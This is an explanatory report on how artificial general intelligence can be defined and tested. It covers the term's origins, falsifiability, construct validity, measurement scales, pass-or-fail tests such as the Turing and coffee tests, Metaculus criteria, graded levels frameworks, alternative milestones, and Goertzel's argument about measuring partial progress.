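# Designing a falsifiable definition and a graded test of artificial general intelligence

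## What a definition and a test of AGI have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth and level of ability of a human mind. The term distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers disagree, however, over which abilities count, how good a system must be at them, whether it has to learn new ones unaided, and which people it has to match, so the same system can be AGI under one definition and fall well short under another. The dispute has practical consequences because, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), regulation, contractual rights and the allocation of capital are among the matters that depend on a public verdict that AGI has arrived.

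### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that automated arms production could set off a new arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or have any skill that their job did not require. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look broader than it was.

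The term used today has a separate origin. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level ability, and Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates it to "2002 or so". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition also differs from Gubrud's in requiring some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers built it. A machine that could replace every clerk and pilot but never learn a new trade might meet Gubrud's definition but not the book's.

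In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the term's popularity to researchers who felt that projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considers the term a slight to everyone with more limited aims. The word "general" has had critics from the start. Goertzel himself concedes no real system will ever be totally general, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines.

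### Definition, operationalisation and test

Arguments about AGI often confuse three things. A definition gives the meaning of the term. An operationalisation specifies observations that anyone could make and that would settle whether something meets the definition. A test is one occasion on which somebody makes those observations. For example, "fluent in French" could be operationalised as being able to handle an unscripted telephone call on any everyday subject to the satisfaction of two native listeners, and a test would be one such call. A critic could reject the test because the line was bad and still accept the operationalisation, or reject the operationalisation because fluency includes writing and still accept the definition.

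In 1950, Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, an early operational test that replaced the question of whether machines can think with an observable contest. Many later proposals do not include an operational test. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme, grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Scientific American notes that it left open which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, and how to establish the human level of skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) goes further by specifying kinds of task, but it does not fix the questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. It also produces a total, the AGI Score, but warns that the total could mislead.

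Most AI testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts of a benchmark with GSM8K, a well-known example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school arithmetic word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Its designers could have chosen different tasks to test reasoning, or a different way to score the answers.

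### A claim that can fail

A claim is falsifiable if a result named in advance would show it to be false. "This system can do what a human mind can do" is not falsifiable. If the system fails to plan a week's meals on a budget, a defender can reply that many people fail at that too, that the instructions were poor, or that nobody meant meal planning. If the system succeeds, a sceptic can always name another task that some person can do. Aguilera Briones points out that phrases of this kind leave unspecified which humans are meant, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

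Here is a falsifiable version, with invented figures. An outside body publishes a list of twelve kinds of desk work and writes five tasks for each, keeping the tasks from the system's developer. Five hundred adults with a secondary education attempt all 60, with ten minutes per task and a web browser, and the median participant completes 48, or 80 per cent. The claim is that the system, as released, will complete at least 48 with the same instructions, time and browser, and it is false if the system completes 47 or fewer.

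The adults in this example supply the human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The threshold depends heavily on whether that group is median adults, well-educated adults or experts. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" can never serve in a theoretical definition, because people vary, no list of tasks is canonical, and nobody has fixed how much time or help counts as normal. The objection is sound when the phrase is used alone, but it is much weaker once the claimant has named the group, the tasks and the resources, because the comparison then has a definite answer, even if another researcher would have preferred a different one.

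*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) lists "falsifiable" among the properties that a good definition must have. Aguilera Briones disagrees, arguing that definitions are not hypotheses, so no experiment can refute them, and that they must instead set conditions that a system can fail to meet. The disagreement is mostly about words, because *On the Definition of Intelligence* uses "falsifiable" to mean that a definition clearly distinguishes intelligent from non-intelligent systems on measurable grounds, which is nearly the same requirement. Either way, the falsifiable claim is that a particular system meets the definition.

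### What a score is evidence of

If the system completes 52 of the 60 tasks, it meets the stated conditions. But it may still lack an ordinary adult's ability at desk work, even if the count is correct. Whether the score shows that ability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

It can fail in several ways. One is contamination, where test items or close copies of them are in a system's training data. The score is then accurate but poor evidence of ability, like the mark of a student who saw the exam paper beforehand. Bean and colleagues report that AI systems do markedly worse on new questions written in the style of GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely reason. A test that works for people may also mislead about machines. Mitchell argues that a machine with a given score on the bar exam or the SAT, the American university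 admissions test, may not be able to do the other things that a person with that score can do.

The same model's score can also depend on its harness, the surrounding software that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and way of acting. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this has an awkward result, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

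Evidence for construct validity comes from testing predictions that could fail and finding that they hold. If a test measures reasoning, its scores should agree with those of other reasoning tests, should not rise merely because a system is good at following formatting instructions, and should predict how well the system reasons in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 53.4 per cent came with evidence of construct validity and only 32.4 per cent with a comparison to a human baseline. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

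### Ranks, intervals and zeros

Whether progress towards AGI can be treated as a quantity depends on the kind of scale used to measure it. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) applies a standard classification of scales to AI. It sorts scales by how much their numbers can be changed without changing what they mean.

A driving test puts people into two classes, which could be labelled 1 and 0 instead of "pass" and "fail". The finishing order of a race gives ranks, which are the same whether the winner led by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. A leaderboard of AI systems also gives ranks. Temperature in Celsius has equal intervals, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.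 Length has a true zero, so two metres is twice as long as one metre in any unit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which tests language models on items whose difficulty is measured with a reference model, uses the same contrast in a side check on whether its ability scores could have a true zero. If they do, changing the reference model should change only the unit, as between two temperature scales that both start at absolute zero.

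Ranking systems is easier than measuring them. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some pairs of systems may be comparable while others are not, and that even a complete ranking may have no natural unit. He would settle for a relative rank, the percentage of other tested systems that a system outperforms, and accepts that this figure will change as new systems are added.

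Calling a system "halfway to AGI" requires a scale with equal intervals, because a ranking gives only the order of systems. If *x* is a system's score, *a* the score at the starting point and *b* the score that stands for AGI, the fraction of the way covered is (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*). On a scale with equal intervals, this fraction stays the same when the units change. For example, 50 degrees Celsius is halfway between the freezing and boiling points of water, and so is its equivalent, 122 degrees Fahrenheit. On a scale that only ranks systems, the fraction can change even when the order does not. Squaring every score between 0 and 100 preserves the order but moves a system at 50 from halfway to a quarter of the way. The scale does not need a true zero, but both end points have to stay fixed. With AGI at 100, a system at 60 has covered 60 per cent of the distance from zero, but only half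 the distance from an earlier system that scored 20.

Equal differences in the percentage of correct answers usually don't represent equal differences in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. On the standard S-shaped curve, four equal steps in ability take a system from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95 and 98, so the first step adds 23 points and the last adds 3. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems reach the flat top of the curve, where their scores are all near the maximum and no longer separate them.

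Statistical models can estimate the underlying ability, but the equal steps on the resulting scale are partly a product of the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls the choice of scale for an unobserved ability arbitrary, and reports the objection that any order-preserving transformation of the estimates gives an equally valid model. Time and physical size do not have this problem because they have their own units.

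### Five demands on a measure

A measure of progress towards AGI has to satisfy five demands.

1. A claim made with it can fail. The tasks, the threshold and the scoring rule have to be public, at least in kind, before the results are known. Aguilera Briones adds that a revised threshold should apply only to later results; otherwise either side can move it once the scores are in.

2. Differences in score mean something. This is partly a matter of the scale and partly of chance. In the invented test of 60 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 80 per cent would typically land about three tasks above or below 48 by luck alone, if the tasks are independent, so a gap of one task between two systems is worth very little. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

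3. Some value stands for AGI. Training energy in kilowatt-hours has equal intervals and a true zero, and no number of kilowatt-hours is AGI. Burnell and colleagues place a system within the range of human scores on each of ten mental faculties, which at least ties the scale to people. Even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny in their view, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

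4. The score predicts performance outside the test. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, as Bean and colleagues observe, and success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

5. It is hard to raise the score without raising the ability. Cheating is the smaller part of this problem. When a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep the techniques that do well on it, and over the years their methods come to fit the benchmark even if everyone acts in good faith. Secret test items help, at the price that outsiders cannot inspect them for errors or bias, which is why Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

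## Pass-or-fail tests and what they leave out

Most of the well-known proposals for recognising AGI are pass-or-fail tests. A system counts as AGI if it performs a particular feat, such as holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a degree. The proposals vary a great deal in how much a pass would show, and a fail usually gives little idea of how far off the system is.

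### Conversation

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions. He meant this as a forecast, but later testers have often used it as a pass mark.

AI systems now pass short versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses internet slang, and in 36 per cent without that persona. The persona gave the model no new knowledge or reasoning ability. Passing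 this test is evidence of skill at imitating a person in a short chat, which is much narrower than AGI.

The Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the Turing test for many years, had the same weakness. The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that programs had to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than intelligence. Longer conversations and expert judges would make the test harder to pass with tricks. But the test would still measure resemblance to a person, so a system that answered every question perfectly in two seconds would fail.

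### Coffee, a degree and a job

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) turned this remark into a test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot has to knock or ring, explain itself, enter when invited, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

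The task is hard because it combines vision, speech, planning and the handling of unfamiliar objects, and because nobody breaks it into separate problems for the robot beforehand. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old with a week's practice could do it in the vast majority of homes. They also think cheating would be extremely difficult, since the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn other household chores too. A well-funded team with a single target might prove this prediction wrong by building a robot that can make coffee anywhere but cannot learn other chores. The proposal also sets no number of homes and no success rate, so one lucky visit could count as a pass. Its proponents call it an equivalent of the Turing test for robots, but they also list it as one of seven milestones on the way to full human ability.

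Goertzel's robot college student test, which he described in New Scientist in 2012, would require a robot to enrol at a university, take classes in the same way as human students and get a degree. Passing would be much broader evidence than making a cup of coffee, because a degree takes years and the lecturers, not the robot's makers, decide what it has to learn. Good exam results would not be enough, because a language model can often answer exam questions when the material was in its training data, whereas the robot has to learn the material from the course. However, each run takes years and produces one result, which also depends on the university and the subject.

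Adams and colleagues describe a high-school version without the physical difficulties. The software joins a real class through a virtual classroom on a big screen and receives the textbooks electronically. It does not have to see or hear, and hidden staff can do this for it if necessary. Researchers would assess its academic progress, how it approaches problems, what the other students think of it and whether its presence affects how much they learn.

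Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he claims that machines with real human-level AI could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He wanted "educable" systems that start with a limited set of built-in abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose machines. Making coffee is one special case of this test. Nilsson also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, which makes his proposal a graded measure with AGI at the top of the scale.

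Ng's Turing-AGI test is a smaller version of the same idea. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work that the subject does not know about in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

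Ng prefers this to a benchmark because developers end up tuning their systems to published questions, at least indirectly, and because a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can choose any work can look for a system's weaknesses. But two judges will set different work, so a pass from one can't be compared with a fail from the other, and Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs a system has to face. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, but taking calls well for three days is evidence about only one such task, plus some evidence that the system can learn on the job.

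### Criteria written for forecasters

Forecasters need more precise conditions, because somebody eventually has to decide who was right. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about "general" AI. This report takes the criteria for the easier question from an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It takes those for the harder question from a copy on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria as the original.

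| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Score at least 75 per cent in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
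| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions |

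A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy.

Both questions also require a single unified system. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs and a simple selector that picks one for each task. Without it, a developer could meet the easier criteria by packaging a chatbot with a game-playing program.

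Systems have met several of the criteria separately. By 2022, language models trained for the purpose had scored above 90 per cent on a large set of Winograd schemas. OpenAI reported an SAT mathematics score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, but outsiders could not check how many SAT exams were in its training data. The program Go-Explore cleared every room in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not talk about what it had done. The Loebner Prize ended without awarding its silver medal, so someone would have to judge what sort of test a system would have had to pass to win it.

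In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model averaged above 90 per cent on the Hendrycks questions, usually called MMLU. The requirement of 75 per cent in every subject is more of a problem, because a system that knows a subject well can fail it if the answer key is wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they checked.

Although the criteria are strict and numerical, either question can be settled without a test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet them. If there is a dispute over the easier question, its author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote on it.

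Both questions were still open in the latest Metaculus listing, from the second half of 2026. The median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. These dates have moved in both directions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027 in August 2025. By June 2026 the median was more than a year later, at 23 June 2028, although AI systems had improved considerably in the meantime. It then moved more than nine months earlier. One plausible reason for the swings is that forecasters have to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether anyone will bother to run an old set of tests.

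### What two outcomes hide

Wozniak's test gives the same failing result to a robot that cannot find the front door and to one that does everything right until it spills the coffee on the way to the sitting room. Somebody who saw only the results would think the second robot was no improvement on the first, and would be surprised if its successor passed a few months later. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show what went wrong, which developers need to know, or whether the system has a jagged profile, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

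The pass mark is usually chosen for convenience. A score of 90 per cent on Winograd schemas doesn't mark any particular change in ability, and the number of rooms on a level of Montezuma's Revenge, 24, was simply the designer's choice. An arbitrary pass mark would do little harm if systems scored well above or below it, but systems that score close to it pass or fail largely by luck.

Suppose a test has 100 independent tasks and a pass mark of 95. A system that succeeds at 94 per cent of such tasks in the long run should fail, and one that succeeds at 96 per cent should pass. A system passes if it fails five tasks or fewer. With a failure rate *q*, the chance of that is the sum of C(100, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(100 − *k*) for *k* from 0 to 5, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks fail. This is about 44 per cent for the weaker system and 79 per cent for the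 stronger one. If each system takes the test once, the chance that the stronger one passes and the weaker one fails is only about 44 per cent. The chance that the weaker one passes and the stronger one fails is about 9 per cent.

A longer test separates the two systems more reliably. With 1,000 tasks and a pass mark of 950, the weaker system passes about 10 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 95 per cent. Repeated attempts make the weaker system more likely to pass if only the successes count. If a developer could take the 100-task test three times, with new tasks each time, and announce the best result, the weaker system would pass more than 80 per cent of the time. This is a concern with the criteria for general AI, which accept a single demonstration of the Turing test or the model car.

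A long list of conditions has the opposite effect, because a system can fail through bad luck on any one of them. The Hendrycks questions cover 57 subjects. If a system had a 95 per cent chance of reaching the mark in each subject, independently of the others, its chance of reaching it in all 57 would be about 5 per cent (0.95^57).

Many people would fail these tests too. By definition, only a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, yet the early Metaculus question describes all its criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder question requires only that at least some humans could meet each criterion, but even this is doubtful for the Hendrycks questions. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that online workers without specialist training got 34.5 per cent right, and estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would get about 90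 per cent. One person averaging 90 per cent across all 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics, would be very unusual. Definitions in words can be just as demanding, since nobody can do "any intellectual task that a human can" if that means every task that some human can do.

A high threshold is still appropriate for some purposes. A company deciding whether to replace its lawyers has no use for a comparison with the average adult. But a system can have general intelligence in the sense that people do and still fail a test that nearly everyone would fail, so labeling that result "not AGI" is misleading.

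### The dispute over moved goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived, or nearly has, often accuse sceptics of adding a new requirement whenever a system meets the old one. Ng writes that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters, by contrast, usually justify the promise by using a much lower standard than the public has in mind. He has seen the confusion put school students off certain subjects and mislead chief executives about where to invest.

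Some changes to the standard for general intelligence are reasonable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, but neither victory persuaded researchers that general intelligence had arrived. Adams and colleagues explain that engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. Anyone who had expected a quiz champion to do such work learned that the quiz was a poor test of it. Changing a test for this reason improves its construct validity, which is different from changing it because of who passed.

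The easier Metaculus question shows how a change can be harmless. Metaculus used to call a system that met the four criteria "an artificial general intelligence" and now calls it "weakly general". Because the criteria were written down, anyone can still check an old forecast against them. Without written criteria, nobody can tell whether the standard has moved or follow Aguilera Briones's rule that a revised threshold should apply only to later results.

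The *State of AI Report 2026*, by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, ends its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction comes with no definition. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but that rule can't be applied to a prediction without conditions. Lee contrasts Benaich's prediction with that of a forecasting panel called LEAP, whose definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date is 2050. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 could come from the definition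 rather than from any disagreement about AI.

### What a yes or no is for

Some decisions have only two outcomes, even when the measurement behind them is graded, such as whether a bet pays out or whether a legal duty applies to a company. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a decision of this kind into their partnership. Under the terms announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel did so. The partners can renegotiate this clause, but while it is in force the panel cannot give a partial score such as 62 per cent.

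These uses are a good argument for thresholds, but not for tests that record only a pass or a fail. English law limits drivers to 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Drivers at 79 and 20 are both within the limit, but their readings still show the difference between them. Scotland's limit is 50, which police can check with the same measurement. Similarly, a contract could refer to a score on a graded measure of AI, and a regulator with different concerns could choose another score on the same scale.

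A threshold on a graded measure can also allow for luck. The parties could require a system to score above the threshold by more than the margin of error, or to pass on several fresh sets of tasks with every attempt recorded. They would have to decide whether wrongly passing a system is worse than wrongly failing one. They might want strong evidence that the system is above the threshold if a pass would release a company from its obligations, but act on a reasonable chance that it is if a pass would trigger safety precautions.

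### Levels in place of a line

The Google DeepMind framework *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) is a halfway form between a single threshold and a scale. It sorts systems by performance and by generality. A narrow system does one task or a clearly limited set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI":

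- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults
- Superhuman: better than all humans.

The framework compares a system with people who have the skill in question, so it compares a translation system with translators rather than with people who don't speak the language. It treats narrow and general systems separately, so Deep Blue can be a Virtuoso at chess without being any closer to AGI. In 2023, Morris and colleagues placed chatbots such as ChatGPT at the Emerging level of general AI. They thought the next level, Competent AGI, was closest to what many earlier writers had meant by AGI. A general system has to reach a level on most tasks, so it can be Competent overall while performing a few tasks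 at the Expert level and a few at the Emerging level.

The framework is clearly better than a pass-or-fail test because it can record progress short of the top level, and because people who disagree about which level counts as AGI can still agree on which level a system has reached. But it has several thresholds instead of one, and luck can still decide whether a system near any of them passes. A system at the 51st percentile gets the same label as one at the 89th, while a gain of one percentile point would move the second system up a level.

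The levels are also ranks, so they do not measure how much ability separates one level from the next. Suppose that the median bookkeeper processes 40 invoices an hour, the 90th percentile 55 and the 99th percentile 100. The step from Competent to Expert is then 15 invoices, and the step from Expert to Virtuoso is 45. In another trade, where the best workers are only slightly better than the good ones, the second step could be smaller than the first. If ability follows a bell curve, the first step is 1.28 standard deviations and the second is 1.04, but the curve is an assumption, and the top level, better than everyone, has no fixed place on it. Knowing that a system went from Emerging to Competent in two years is therefore no basis for predicting when it will reach Expert.

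### Milestones other than AGI

Some writers would rather replace AGI with a different event. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, made this case in January 2026. The commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed because the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But she did not think the argument was worth much effort, because phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people. She tries to avoid the term AGI altogether.

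Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, and the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair their buildings and power supply, mine raw materials, make new chips and cope with unforeseen shortages. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd. She sees this as an advantage of the milestone, because it exposes a disagreement that is easy to miss when people just talk about AGI.

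The milestone has a clear meaning, and it matters for the risk that Cotra works on, since AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. It works much less well as a test, because nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Observers would have to infer the answer from how much of the supply chain runs without people, and Cotra expects a period when it is unclear whether the remaining human workers are replaceable. The milestone is also pass-or-fail. A graded version, such as the share of the chip industry's work that machines do, would better show how close AI systems were to reaching it.

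More modest milestones are easier to observe. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and notes that forecasters who talk about "timelines" are often predicting different things. Two people can agree on when the first will arrive but disagree by years about the second.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that any threshold of ability is worth waiting for. They argue that an announcement of AGI would not help businesses plan or governments decide what to do. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. The economic effects of AI depend on how quickly organisations find uses for it and change the way they work, a process they think takes decades. A definition of AGI based on ability therefore doesn't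 predict those effects, and a definition based on the effects could only be applied long after a system was built.

This is a strong objection to treating the day a system passes a test as a turning point. It is a weaker objection to the tests themselves, because a measure of ability can be accurate and useful without predicting economic growth. Cotra partly accepts the point, since her milestone requires AI systems to be working throughout the supply chain, not just capable of doing so. But she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability exists. Both views could be right if chip factories and AI companies automate quickly while hospitals and schools take decades.

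## Whether theory allows a single scale of general intelligence

A test can measure progress towards AGI only if a half-built AGI scores higher on it than a system that has made no such progress. In the early 2010s, several researchers who had helped to establish the term AGI doubted that any such test existed. By then, others had defined a mathematical scale that gives every possible system a score, from a program that acts at random to a perfect learner, although nobody can calculate the scores exactly.

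### The case against measuring partial progress

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) noted that AGI researchers broadly agreed that a feat such as earning a degree would be reasonable evidence of finished AGI, but could not agree on a test that would show a system was 25 or 50 per cent of the way there. The candidates included making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, completing an elementary school's reading curriculum and learning any video game from experience. For each one, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program built for the test could.

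Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation has four steps.

1. General intelligence with limited computing power depends on several components working together, such as different kinds of memory that each learn in their own way. They call this cognitive synergy.
2. A system with only some of the components is therefore far worse than the complete one. In their illustration, a system with all ten components has human-level intelligence, a system with eight is severely impaired, and a system with six or seven can hardly do anything.
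3. For any single task, somebody could build a system that is much simpler than any six of the components and does the task much better than those six would. They call the combination of this premise with cognitive synergy "tricky cognitive synergy".
4. On any intermediate test, a narrow system will therefore beat a partly built AGI, so a good score is not evidence of progress towards AGI.

Most of the argument depends on step 3. If the first two steps were true but step 3 were false, a system with eight components would still do better than one with six, and a test could detect the improvement even if both scores were low. Goertzel and Wigmore support step 3 by suggesting that components that have to work together are more complicated and harder to build than components that work alone. They found this in their own AGI project, OpenCog.

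The first three steps are conjecture. Goertzel and Wigmore say they have not proved anything and that no theorist has produced a list of ten necessary components. A neuropsychologist who commented on their post offered some support for synergy, noting that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory. But people with severe memory loss can often still hold a conversation, so the human brain does not fail as completely as the illustration suggests.

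Goertzel and Wigmore conclude from this argument that AGI developers should not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI may be as little use as two-thirds of a brain. This advice is also a reason for caution, because a project that was going nowhere would have no impressive results either, and nobody could tell it apart from one that was on track. They insist that they are not trying to avoid tests and would like to have results to show sceptics and funders.

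There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is about single tasks, but a test can include many tasks that the developers do not know about in advance, and a narrow system built for one of them would fail the rest. Russell Wallace made this point in a mailing-list discussion of the post. Goertzel replied that which system scored highest would then depend on how the tasks were weighted. This reply does not depend on synergy, and it applies to any scale that combines several tasks into one number.

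### What language models have done to the argument

Language models have since improved gradually and at many things at once, without their developers building a separate program for each subject. The average score on the Hendrycks questions rose from about 44 per cent for the largest version of GPT-3 in 2020 to 86 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023, and o1 later passed 90 per cent. Contamination may account for part of the rise, but successive models also became better at translation, programming and conversation, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

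In a comment below the 2011 post, a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress an extract from Wikipedia, as a measure of progress that nobody could game. Compressing text well requires predicting well what comes next. Goertzel answered that adjusting existing methods would bring small gains, that a human-like mind linked to a compressor would probably do very well, and that progress between those two points might not be feasible. Language models are trained to predict text, and they have made much of their progress in that range.

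An experiment could test step 3. After the developers of a general system had finished it, outside testers would choose 100 tasks. For each task, a separate team would build a narrow system that uses less computing power and does not contain the general system or a copy of it. Tricky cognitive synergy implies that the narrow system should do better on every task if the general system is well short of AGI. A chess program would certainly beat a language model at chess, but a language model would probably beat small purpose-built programs at summarising an unfamiliar contract or answering a customer's complaint. A few clear wins like these for the general system would refute a premise about "any given task".

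A defender could reply that language models are a different technology, not partly built AGIs, and will stop improving before they reach AGI. This may be true, but the defender would have to say beforehand what a partly built AGI looks like, or no result could count against the argument. A weaker and more plausible version of the argument is that some abilities, such as a lasting memory, may add little until others are in place and then improve performance on many tasks at once. A graded measure would then still be possible, but it would be a poor guide to how much work remained.

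### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, were also pessimistic about measurement, but for a different reason. In the roadmap that includes the coffee test, they judged a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement system for AGI to be "practically impossible" because general intelligence in humans is so varied. A person can be much better at one kind of thinking than another, and two people with the same overall level can have very different strengths. If one is better with words and the other with shapes, we can't rank them without deciding how much each ability counts.

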